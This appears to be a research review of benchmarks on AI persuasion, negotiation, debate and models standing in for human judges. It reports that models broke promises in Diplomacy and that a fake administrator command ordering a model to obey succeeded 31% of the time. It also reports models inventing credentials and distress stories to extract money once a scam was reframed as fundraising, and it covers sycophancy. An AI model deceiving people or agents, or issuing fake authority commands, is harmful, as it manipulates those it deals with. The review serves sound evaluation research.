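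These gains don't show that reasoning makes a model more persuasive, because players that share a goal or look for an efficient split can do well without changing each other's minds. Part of the benefit probably comes from calculation and following the rules. In English, reasoning raised Claude 4's score in the balloon game from 26.2 to 83.8, but in Deal or No Deal only from 90.1 to 94.4. The balloon game requires a player to find the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, which is hard to do without working through it step by step.

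### Making promises that others believe

In most of the bargaining tests, a deal takes effect as soon as both sides accept it, but in the board game Diplomacy, agreements are not binding. Up to seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. Each turn, they exchange messages, often to arrange alliances, and then submit their orders simultaneously. A player can promise to support a neighbour's attack and then invade the neighbour instead.

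Meta's Cicero (2022) reached human-level play in Diplomacy by combining a language model with a separate program for planning moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, not communication skill. Cicero also needed extensive training on games between people. Duffy and colleagues built a version that ordinary language models can play without special training.

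In a test of reliability, four models each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The table gives the percentage broken for each kind of promise.

| | Stay neutral | Not attack | Join an attack | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
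| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 19 | 60 | 66 |
| Mistral Small | 23 | 29 | 78 | 76 |
| Qwen3 | 25 | 34 | 62 | 74 |
| Kimi K2 | 30 | 49 | 62 | 72 |

The kinds of promises Kimi K2 and Gemini made explain little of the difference in how often they broke them. Kimi K2 made many more promises to join attacks than Gemini did, and all the models often broke such promises. But if Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

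Duffy and colleagues think the models understand which promises require a sacrifice to keep. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas supporting another unit requires a precise order, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. A broken promise may therefore be a mistake rather than a deception. The judging adds uncertainty too, since GPT-4o judges agreed with one another on 84% of a sample of 50 messages.

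To be credible, a player must keep its promises and the other players must trust it. After each round of messages, the players rated their relationships from "enemy" to "ally". A growing army usually makes a player unpopular, but the others stayed on good terms with OpenAI's o3 even when it was strong. In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, territory and speed of victory. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to attack its allies. Kimi K2 may also have gained more from being able to talk.

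In a separate experiment, Turkey had to win over six powers that all regarded it as an enemy. Mistral Small played the other powers, and the researchers told Turkey which method to use. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had almost no effect. Lying improved a relationship in 11% of attempts, and a sincere apology also did better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey Turkey worked in 31% of attempts.

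The fake command exploits a model's training to follow instructions, so its success is weak evidence of how persuasive the sender would be with people. The experiment also measured only the relationships Mistral Small reported, and a power that stops calling Turkey an enemy may still attack it in the next turn.

### Resisting persuasion

OpenAI's MakeMePay test tried different models as the con artist but always used GPT-4o as the target. *AREG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim, 2026) had eight models play both roles. The persuader poses as a friendly fundraiser or salesperson and has ten turns to get money from a target that holds $100. An arbiter counts only explicit and unconditional commitments to pay. If the target ends with $70, the persuader scores 0.3 and the target 0.7. Each model played every other model five times in each role, for 280 games, and received separate Elo ratings for persuading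 and resisting.

The models' ratings for persuading and for resisting persuasion had a correlation of only 0.33. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading but fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 ranked first at resisting and fifth at persuading. As the target, GPT-5.2 gave no money in 66% of its games.

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that persuading and resisting are separate abilities, but eight models are too few to establish this. The correlation between the two has a p-value of 0.42 and a rough 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.85, so the abilities could be closely related or even opposed.

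Every model had a higher rating for resisting persuasion than for persuading because of the scoring. Both ratings started at 1,500, and targets usually kept most of their money, so the ratings for resisting rose and those for persuading fell.

In the transcripts, targets that asked for proof, such as a fundraiser's credentials, tended to keep more of their money (a correlation of 0.38). Flat refusals were associated with slightly worse results (−0.14), but this doesn't show that refusing is a mistake, since a target may refuse more often when it is under heavier pressure. Persuaders did better when they made at least three requests than when they asked for one large sum. This may be partly because they were already succeeding, since a persuader that has just received money has a good reason to ask again.

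Sakhawat and colleagues also report that models refused to "act as a scammer" but invented identities, credentials and stories of distress when told to be a friendly fundraiser. A safety test that only asked a model to run a scam would miss this deception.

AREG rewards a target for never paying, so it can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. In the quiz where Claude and paid humans gave advice, people who ignored every persuader would have avoided being misled by false arguments but missed the help of true ones. A fuller test of resistance would include some requests that the target should accept.

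### Understanding the argument

A model might persuade people without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Adrian de Wynter and Tangming Yuan tested this in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* using 51 debates, 38 between a person and an OpenAI model and 13 between two models. Some of the models followed formal rules for debating. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that any of the debaters were AI, scored the arguments. In the debates with a human participant, they rated 51% of the models' arguments and 31% of the people's as particularly good.

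De Wynter and Yuan also played recordings of the debates to 15 listeners. Those who didn't know AI was involved reported changing their beliefs 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who did know. Each group had only five people, so one or two unusual listeners could shift these figures a lot.

The researchers then asked four other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to score the same arguments. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.86 among the annotators, but between the models and the annotators it never exceeded 0.6 and was usually much lower. The models also chose the debater they had given the most points as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

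These results don't quite establish that a model can persuade without understanding the debate, because the models that scored the arguments were not the ones that debated. GPT-4 Turbo may have understood its own arguments better than GPT-4o understood them from a transcript. The choice of winner is also a weak standard, since agreement among the annotators was only 0.41. The scores for individual arguments are stronger evidence, although a model can follow an argument and still score it differently from how people would. A more direct test would have a model debate a question and then identify the weakest step in its own argument.

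## Can an AI stand in for the human listener or judge?

Many tests of persuasion, negotiation and debate use a language model in place of a person, because people are slow and expensive. The model may replace the person being persuaded, the other party in a negotiation or the judge of a finished debate. Each replacement can mislead researchers. A model being persuaded may change its stated position for reasons that would not move a person, a model negotiator may give in to tactics that a person would resist, and a model judge may choose different speeches from the ones people prefer.

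### Would the same reply change a person's mind?

People on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI used for one of its persuasion tests, award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, so these awards can be used to check simulated persuadees. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the author of the post, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

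Half of the replies had earned a delta, so guessing at random would match the real author 50% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, matched the author 59% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, the worst, 54%. Their kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.18 and 0.08.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. The table gives the percentage of replies that changed a model's view, calculated from the error rates that Chen and colleagues report.

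| | Replies that earned a delta | Replies that did not | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the author | 84 | 75 | 80 |
| GLM-4.7, playing the author | 38 | 27 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24 | 17 | 20 |

Gemini and GLM-4.7 were wrong about equally often, but a benchmark would rate most replies as persuasive with Gemini as the persuadee and most as unpersuasive with GLM-4.7. The last row comes from a second version of the test, in which the models predicted, as outside observers, whether a reply would change the author's view. All eight models accepted fewer replies in this version, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 80% to 20%. Chen and colleagues think a model playing the author is more inclined to give in because the argument is addressed to it. This would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is talking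 to them.

Some of the disagreement may be due to the test rather than the models. The models had no information about the author beyond the post, and a reply counted as a failure even if it started an exchange that later changed the author's mind. Chen and colleagues compared the models only with the post authors, not with other people reading the same replies. A stranger playing the author might also do little better than chance.

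### Which arguments do models overrate?

Agreement between models and people seemed to depend on the kind of appeal in the reply, but not measurably on whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of the people who wrote the posts but an average of 24% of the models. Only about 60 replies were of this kind, so the human figure has a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Replies that combined an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, with other appeals persuaded models more often than people. For example, replies that combined reasoning, credibility and emotion persuaded 57% of the people and 66% of the models.

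People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new content, while models preferred replies that reused the words of the original post. A system trained to persuade these models might so learn to repeat its listener's words, which would make it less persuasive to people.

Chen and colleagues also describe models as more responsive than people to formatting such as bullet points. Their evidence is weak, because the estimated effects for models and people are nearly the same size. Only the effect for models is statistically significant, probably because the analysis pooled the judgments of all eight models and so had far more data for them than for people.

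### How beliefs move during a conversation

A single reply can't show whether a simulated listener changes its views over a conversation as people do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 tried to persuade people recruited online, who rated their agreement with a claim after each of its messages. In one analysis of 84 people, about half ended an average of only 4 points out of 100 closer to GPT-5's position. The others moved an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back.

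The researchers compared three simulated persuadees. The first was a language model instructed to play a person with a given opinion. The second received the same instruction and a description of how that opinion depended on related beliefs. For the claim that social media make people stupid, a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. At each turn, it split the persuader's message into separate points, slightly adjusted the probability of each belief those points concerned, and wrote a reply based on the result.

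Moore and colleagues then tested the simulators with a persuader that gave no reasons. In every turn it wrote only "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. The two simulators that relied on a language model alone moved an average of 8 and 10 points more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the repeated sentence moved the simulated listener 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it less than one. The Bayesian network moved 7 points less in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5.

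The choice of simulator also changed which persuader seemed best. Moore and colleagues compared the program that repeats one sentence with five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The program ranked above four of them when the listener was the plain language model, above all five when the listener was the model with the extra description, and below all five when it was the Bayesian network. Moore and colleagues did not try the repeated sentence on people, but it seems unlikely that people would find it more persuasive than arguments.

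The simulators could also be much easier to move in one direction than the other. The model with the extra description moved 92 points towards letting felons vote when the persuader argued for it, but did not move at all when it started from the opposite view and the persuader argued against it. This imbalance averaged 24 points for that simulator, 15 for the plain language model and 8 for the Bayesian network.

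It is less certain that the Bayesian network behaves like a person. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the other two simulators, but the scores came from GPT-5.4, and relying on them assumes that GPT-5.4 knows how people behave. In a more direct test, Moore and colleagues compared each simulator's final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian network and 0.145 for each of the others, too small a difference to separate them. The test covered only one proposition, and the researchers call its result a pilot signal.

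Sometimes the listener is meant to be a model. In *Persuade Me If You Can* (2025), Bozdag and colleagues set up conversations between language models to measure how well each model persuades and how easily it is persuaded. This helps predict what happens when AI agents deal with one another. The model stands in for a human listener only when researchers use the results to draw conclusions about people.

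### Models that decide legal cases

A model can also seem hard to persuade because it doesn't understand the arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied this with 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The appeal judges had disagreed in every case, so any answer was open to dispute. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and models in 20 configurations decided who should win.

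The advocates took each side at random, so an advocate that wins much more than half of its cases must be winning through its arguments. Suttle and Lillis measure a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the judge's persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. It is zero if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins.

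All the judges were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pair, the range was 63% to 91%.

Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the arguments in some of the cases. In a separate test, they asked each judge for a verdict before showing it any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the side it had ruled against. The table gives percentages for four of the judges.

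| | Wins by the stronger advocate | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by one-sided argument | Same, with the judge's first verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70 | 26 | 93 | 69 |
| GPT-5 nano | 59 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 nano look equally independent of the advocate in the first column, but for different reasons. GPT-5.1 mostly kept to its own view of the case, whereas GPT-5 nano, which ran with minimal reasoning, could hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the order was different, compared with 50% for random verdicts, and was swayed by most one-sided arguments.

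Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its verdict when given only the facts and the opposing argument. It did so five times as often when the conversation also included its first verdict, followed by a user arguing for the other side. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to sycophancy. In persuasion benchmarks, the persuadee also usually states an opinion before the conversation. If the persuadee is a model, stating that opinion may itself make it easier to persuade.

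### When the opponent is a model

Readiness to agree can also distort a negotiation. Pretending to be desperate improved results against GPT-4, and in the MIT competition one agent did well by tricking other agents into revealing private information. An agent that wins with such tactics may have found a weakness in one model, or in models generally, that people don't share.

Researchers could test whether an advantage carries over to people by having the same agents negotiate with both models and people in the same scenarios. The table gives invented figures for the average gain in dollars from two tactics. The last two columns show two possible results with people.

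| Tactic | Against a model | Against people: result A | Against people: result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the demand | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Explaining the price | 60 | 45 | 55 |

In result A, people concede less than the model does, but repeating the demand is still the better tactic. The model would correctly identify that tactic but be a poor guide to how much money an agent will make. In result B, the model would point to the wrong tactic. With only two tactics, the model and people could rank them the same way by luck, so a convincing test would need a dozen or more agents that differ in style and skill. PieArena's sessions with students involved only GPT-5, so they can't show whether the paper's ranking of thirteen models would hold against people.

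Testing an agent against several different models would expose a tactic that works on only one of them. But it can't replace a test with people, because models may share a weakness. In Chen and colleagues' study, even the two models that agreed least with each other (a kappa of 0.19) agreed slightly more than any model agreed with the human authors.

### When the judge is a model

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested 23 models as debate judges on 631 speeches from the research behind IBM's Project Debater. About 15 people had already rated each speech. The strongest models ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores and exaggerated the gaps between speeches.

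A model can therefore agree with people in one respect and disagree in another. The table shows invented scores from 1 to 5 for four speeches.

| | Speech 1 | Speech 2 | Speech 3 | Speech 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge A | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Judge B | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Judge B gives the same average score as people, and its score for a typical speech differs from theirs by 0.45 points, compared with 0.75 for judge A. But judge B can't tell the best speech from the worst. Judge A puts the speeches in the right order, so it would be better for picking winners. Judge A's scores would be misleading in a study that reported the size of a difference, because it puts speeches 1 and 4 three points apart when people put them only 1.2 apart. They would also be misleading in a study that counted every speech above 3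 as good.

Sternlicht and colleagues used only opening speeches, so their results give little evidence of whether a model can judge a rebuttal. *DebateBench* covers 32 whole debates of eight speeches each. Models read the official judging manual and a transcript, then rank the four teams and score every speaker. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024.

All three models were wrong by about one place per team on average when they ranked the teams. A random ranking of four teams would be wrong by 1.25 places, so the models were only slightly better than chance. About 70% of their speaker scores were within 5 points of the official score, on a scale from 50 to 100. Giving every speaker 80, the average official score, would probably have come that close more often. The official scores have a standard deviation of 2.69, so if they follow a bell curve, about 94% of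 them are within 5 points of 80.

Newer models may do much better. The comparison also puts models at a disadvantage, because the official judges heard the speeches while the models read transcripts. Software produced and corrected the transcripts, and people then checked them.

### How closely do people agree?

We can't expect a model to agree with people more often than people agree with one another. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments and choose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs (56%, kappa = 0.12). A model that agreed with either graduate on 56% of the pairs would do as well as the other graduate.

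The two graduates' overall preferences were more informative than their individual choices. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as did the model judges. But the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. The model judges apparently responded to something in GPT-4o's arguments that mattered less to the graduates, though two people are too few to represent lawyers in general.

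Models also disagree with one another about what makes a good case. In Suttle and Lillis's study, Gemini 3 Pro and one version of GPT-5.1 favoured the advocate who made fewer arguments, while all four Qwen configurations favoured the one who made more. A researcher could therefore conclude that adding arguments helps or hurts, depending on which model they used as the judge.

### How to check a substitute

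The most basic check is to have people and the model assess some of the same items. Agreement with people in an earlier study isn't enough, because changing the prompt can change a model's judgments. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting 80% of replies to 20% when only its role in the prompt changed. The people should also resemble those the study is about, since a model that matches experienced debate judges may still be a poor substitute for voters.

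Researchers can use human ratings to correct a model judge's scores. For example, the model might score 1,000 speeches by each of two debating systems, while people score 100 from each system.

| | Model's average score | People's average minus the model's, on the shared speeches | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.4 | +0.2 | 3.6 |
| System B | 3.1 | +0.7 | 3.8 |

The model gives system A the higher score, but it underrates system B by more than it underrates A, so correcting the scores puts B ahead. Applying the same correction to both systems would have left A ahead, so researchers need human ratings for every system they compare. If the gap between the human and model scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, rating 100 speeches per system gives each correction a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

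Using judge models from several companies helps show how much a result depends on the choice of judge. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to agree with one another more than with people. Each judge should also see every pair of arguments in both orders, since swapping the order changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts in Suttle and Lillis's study.

Along with the average score, researchers should report how often the model judge disagrees with people, how often people disagree with one another, and whether the ranking changes with the judge. If system A wins with two judges and loses with a third, readers can't tell from the average alone that the result depends on the judge.

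## Do the results from the three settings agree?

Language models have clearly beaten people in some of these tests and tied with them in others. The table gives the main results. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the two chat experiments, Salvi and colleagues the timed debates, Belluzzo and colleagues the Oxford-style debates, and Zhu and colleagues the negotiations.

| Setting | Model | Human comparator | Who had to be moved | Did anyone argue back? | Outcome |
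|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about policy | Several leading models | 56 elite debaters | A persuadee | Only the persuadee | AI moved people 6.0 pp further |
| Chat about a donation | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 canvassers | A persuadee with £1 to spend | Only the persuadee | AI raised an extra 21.3% of the bonus, canvassers 6.6% |
| Timed debate | GPT-4 without personal data | Ordinary people | The opponent | Yes, the opponent | No clear difference |
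| Oxford-style debate | Llama 3.1 405B | 20 experienced debaters | Five raters | Yes, the opponent | AI won 51.2% |
| Price negotiation | GPT-5 | Business students | The other party | Yes, the other party | AI took 60.3% of the pie |
| Job negotiation | GPT-5 with scaffolding | Business students with coaching | The other party | Yes, the other party | AI took 46.2% of the pie |

The models do better than the people in both chats and in the price negotiation. In the other three rows, the difference between the model and the people could be due to chance.

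### Why the scores don't convert

When two sides are evenly matched, a pie share and a win rate are both 50%, and the difference between two percentage-point shifts is zero. GPT-5 is 10.3 points above an even result against the students on price, Llama 3.1 is 1.2 points above one against the debaters, and the chat models are 6.0 points above one. But the first number is based on dollars in a deal, the second on verdicts, and the third on points on a scale of agreement.

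An average pie share also doesn't show how often one side does better. GPT-5 would average 60.3% if it took 60.3% of every deal, or if it took 80% of half the deals and 40.6% of the rest. It would get more than the student in every deal in the first case, but in only half of them in the second.

A shift in opinion can be turned into something like a win rate, but only with an assumption about how much people vary. Take two people who start with the same view, one of whom talks with an AI and the other with a debater. If final ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that the AI's persuadee ends up agreeing more is

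win rate = Φ(d / (σ√2))

d is the AI's average lead, σ is the standard deviation of final ratings among people who started with the same view, and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. With a lead of 6 points and a σ of 10, the AI would win 66% of these comparisons. With a σ of 20, roughly what the confidence intervals in the chat study imply, it would win 58%.

By this estimate, a clear lead in chat and a draw in debate are therefore only about 7 points of win rate apart, and the debate result alone has a margin of error of at least 4 points. The conversion puts the results in the same units, but they still measure different things, because the person being persuaded in a chat can move a long way without changing sides, while a debate rater has to name a winner.

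The settings also differ in whether the people a model is compared with can affect its score. A skilled negotiator can refuse a model's offer, and a skilled debater can refute its argument. In the chat experiments, the AI and the human persuaders talked to different people, so a champion debater could not weaken the AI's case.

### Why debaters draw in one format and lose in the other

The remaining gap may be real, and several differences between the two studies could explain it. Belluzzo and colleagues used an older model, an opponent answered the model, and raters rather than persuadees judged the result. A formal debate may also keep both sides to speeches of similar length.

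Debating skill also seems to make little difference to how persuasive someone is in a chat. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed people's views, compared with the active control, in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Human persuaders | Effect (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
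| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 |

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and averaged almost nine years of experience. Yet they did only 1.1 points better than members of the public who had won an online persuasion tournament. They would presumably have beaten those amateurs easily in a formal debate. Part of the conflict between the results may therefore arise because people were using their best skills in only one of the formats.

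The model's age may explain why the two results differ. Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, whereas the chat experiments included models from as late as 2026. In the earlier benchmark of 19 models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by between 8 and 9 percentage points, about as far as the elite debaters did in the later experiments. A model of Llama's generation might therefore have matched elite debaters in a chat too, and the two results would then not conflict. This comparison is rough because the two chat studies used different issues and participants, and the later conversations were generally longer.

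A current model can also lose its lead when it has to write short messages at human speed. Under those limits, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Multiplying the average message length by the average number of turns roughly estimates how much each persuader wrote.

| | Words per message | Turns | Words per conversation |
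|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | 6.5 | about 1,900 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 6.4 | about 350 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | about 280 |

The unrestricted AI won while writing nearly seven times as much as the coached debaters. The restriction hardly changed the number of turns, so the AI did not win by keeping people in the conversation longer. No model could write that much more than its opponent in a debate where both sides have the same number of turns and similar limits on each speech.

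The debaters' improvement fits the same account. After coaching, they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, and their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not significant. AI gained 4.2 points from making about three times as many claims. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, 54% more claims should add about 1.6 points, which is well within the margin of error of the debaters' gain.

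An opponent can expose a weak or false claim that the person being persuaded would accept. Carro and colleagues come closest to testing this. In their debates, two copies of a model argued under the same word limit, with instructions to point out flaws in each other's reasoning and never concede. People became more accurate in their judgements after these debates, but not after hearing from a single advocate.

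An opponent would reduce AI's lead over people in persuasion only if people refute AI better than AI refutes people, and a debate between two copies of one model can't show whether they do. An opponent might even increase the lead. If a model makes thirty claims in one speech and a person has time to answer five, a rater may treat the other twenty-five as conceded.

The timed debates don't settle this either, because GPT-4 was also an old model and had to follow the same timetable as the other debaters.

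A rater can name one side the winner without changing her own view, so Llama might have moved raters' opinions further than the human debaters did, even though it won only about half of the verdicts. The results of Belluzzo and colleagues make that less likely, because raters' opinions tended to move towards the winning side whether it was the model or a person. Since the wins were almost evenly divided, the changes of opinion probably were too, unless the model's wins moved people much further than the humans' wins did.

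Raters may still differ from persuadees in what they believe at the start. In the chat experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those whose agreement was fairly high (the 75th). This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement. Among people who opposed the statement at first, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. AI's lead was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue. A panel of well-informed or sympathetic raters could therefore make AI's lead look smaller than it would be with typical persuadees. Raters also can't ask questions, so they never get answers written for them.

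Only one of these explanations, the limit on the AI's messages, has been part of a randomised experiment with human and AI persuaders, and that limit combined length with speed. The evidence about the model's age is indirect. Either the limit or the model's age could alone explain the draw, so the existing results can't show which one did. They also provide little evidence about how much an opponent or a neutral rater matters.

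One large experiment could separate them. Llama 3.1 and a current model would each argue with and without a word limit, and half of the conversations would include a human opponent. Both the person addressed and an onlooker would rate the motion before and after the conversation. In some conversations, a human would replace the model as the persuader, for comparison.

### Would more information help in a negotiation?

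AI may persuade people in chats by supplying more information, but it is unclear whether this would also help it win negotiations. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of claims in a negotiation while holding the offers fixed, so any answer has to be inferred from how the tests work.

In a chat about nuclear power, the facts are public, so an extra claim carries almost no risk for the persuader. In a negotiation, some of the most useful facts are private, and revealing them can lose the negotiator money. Suppose a seller will take no less than 400 dollars for a camera and the buyer will pay up to 600. The buyer thinks the seller's limit is 480, and the two are heading for a price halfway between 480 and 600, which is 540. To show that the camera is in demand, the seller mentions that a dealer has offered 400. The buyer now aims for the midpoint between 400 and 600, which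 is 500, so a true and relevant claim has cost the seller 40 dollars.

Claims about the camera itself are safer, but they may not achieve much in a typical negotiation test. If the buyer's brief says the camera is worth 600 dollars to her, facts about the lens can't raise that value to 650. A real buyer is often unsure what something is worth to her, so information could raise the price she is willing to pay. Negotiation tests with fixed values may therefore understate how much a well-informed seller would gain in a shop.

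Revealing information can also help both parties when they negotiate over several issues. In the earlier example of a job offer, the candidate and the recruiter can find the best deal if each briefly says which issue matters most to them. But a candidate who adds that her savings will run out next month weakens her position. A negotiator has to judge which facts to reveal, and being able to produce many facts quickly doesn't give a model that judgement.

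The results against business students slightly support this argument. GPT-5 had a clear advantage on price, where there is relatively little to discuss, but none in the job negotiation, where it could have said more about more issues. If its advantage came mainly from saying more, the opposite result would have been more likely. But the students had just been coached for the job negotiation, and GPT-5 was always the buyer in the price exercise, so these differences could have produced the pattern.

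Experience may also matter more in bargaining. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators or salespeople might have done better than the human persuaders they tested. A simple follow-up experiment could have people negotiate with the same model under different word limits, while a separate program chooses the model's offers. If the model earned no more with longer messages, the advantage of writing more would not extend to that kind of negotiation.

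### Do methods that change opinions also change actions?

A negotiation ends with an action, accepting or refusing a deal, while most chat benchmarks end with an opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods that change people's opinions also change their actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. The conversations averaged seven minutes.

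Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a petition page and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it. They could stop at any point. An active control group had the same opportunity to sign.

A persuasive conversation raised the proportion of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The two experiments used different prompts and partly different petitions and models, so the larger effect in the second doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months.

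The first experiment had 15 conditions, combining five models with three kinds of prompt. Conditions that did more to increase support for a petition did not produce noticeably more signatures (r = 0.05). The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was significant.

These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With 15 conditions, a result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5. With eight, a result of 0.18 is compatible with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies in the second experiment also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, and with so little variation, a correlation would be hard to detect.

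The participants' reports of how much they had learned are more informative. In the first experiment, conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signatures was −0.15, and the upper end of its margin of error was only about 0.4. In the second experiment, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

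Prompting a model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment, it produced the fewest signatures. The table gives the results for four of the strategies.

| Strategy | Increase in signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Any combination of the other seven | 23.7 |
| Making a specific plan for when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
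| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Every strategy persuaded many people to sign, including information, but information lost the advantage it had in changing opinions. In the first experiment, it raised signing by 12 points, about the same as the 13 points for randomly chosen prompts.

A likely reason is that the two outcomes depend on different people. The conversations changed opinions mostly among those who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. Suppose one person rates her support at 2 out of 7 and another at 6. Facts might move the first person to 4, but she still has little reason to sign. The second person needs no convincing and may sign if someone asks her to do it now. Political scientists call the first process persuasion and the second mobilisation. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose only because strong supporters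 had no room to move up the scale, and concluded that it did not.

### How the donation result fits

AI beat professional canvassers at raising money as well as at changing opinions. This is compatible with the finding that effects on opinions and actions are unrelated, which means only that the conditions that changed opinions more did not tend to change actions more. For example, if three prompts shifted opinions by 4, 8 and 12 points and raised signing by 15, 14 and 15 points, the correlation would be zero even though every prompt produced many extra signatures.

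Hackenburg and colleagues also chose a different method for the donation experiment. They had Claude explain what an individual donation achieves, because this kind of information had been effective at getting people to act in the petition experiments. Claude still gave people facts, as the models in the policy chats did, but these facts were about the consequences of acting.

Claude may have used other methods too. It got higher ratings from persuadees than the canvassers did on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about. The largest differences were for helping people plan how to act (15.0 points on a 100-point scale) and leading them towards a commitment (12.6 points). The difference for explaining the effect of a donation was 10.3 points. Someone who has just decided to give money may rate the whole conversation generously, so these ratings don't show which methods caused the donations.

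The petition experiments had a much smaller effect on giving. In the first one, participants gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, compared with the extra 21.3% that Claude raised in the later experiment. But the models in the first were trying to get signatures, so the donations were a side effect. The two experiments also used different causes, models and bonus sizes.

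Hackenburg and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.6 in the donation experiment, because it had consistently done best in their policy chats. Without a weaker model for comparison, the experiment can't show whether a model that is better at changing opinions also raises more money. For the same reason, ranking models by how much they change opinions is an uncertain guide to which one would get a reluctant buyer to accept a deal.

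### The same models in different settings

Researchers could test whether the three settings measure a common skill by ranking the same models in at least two of them. No published comparison appears to do this with the same versions of eight or more models, so a useful rank correlation can't be calculated.

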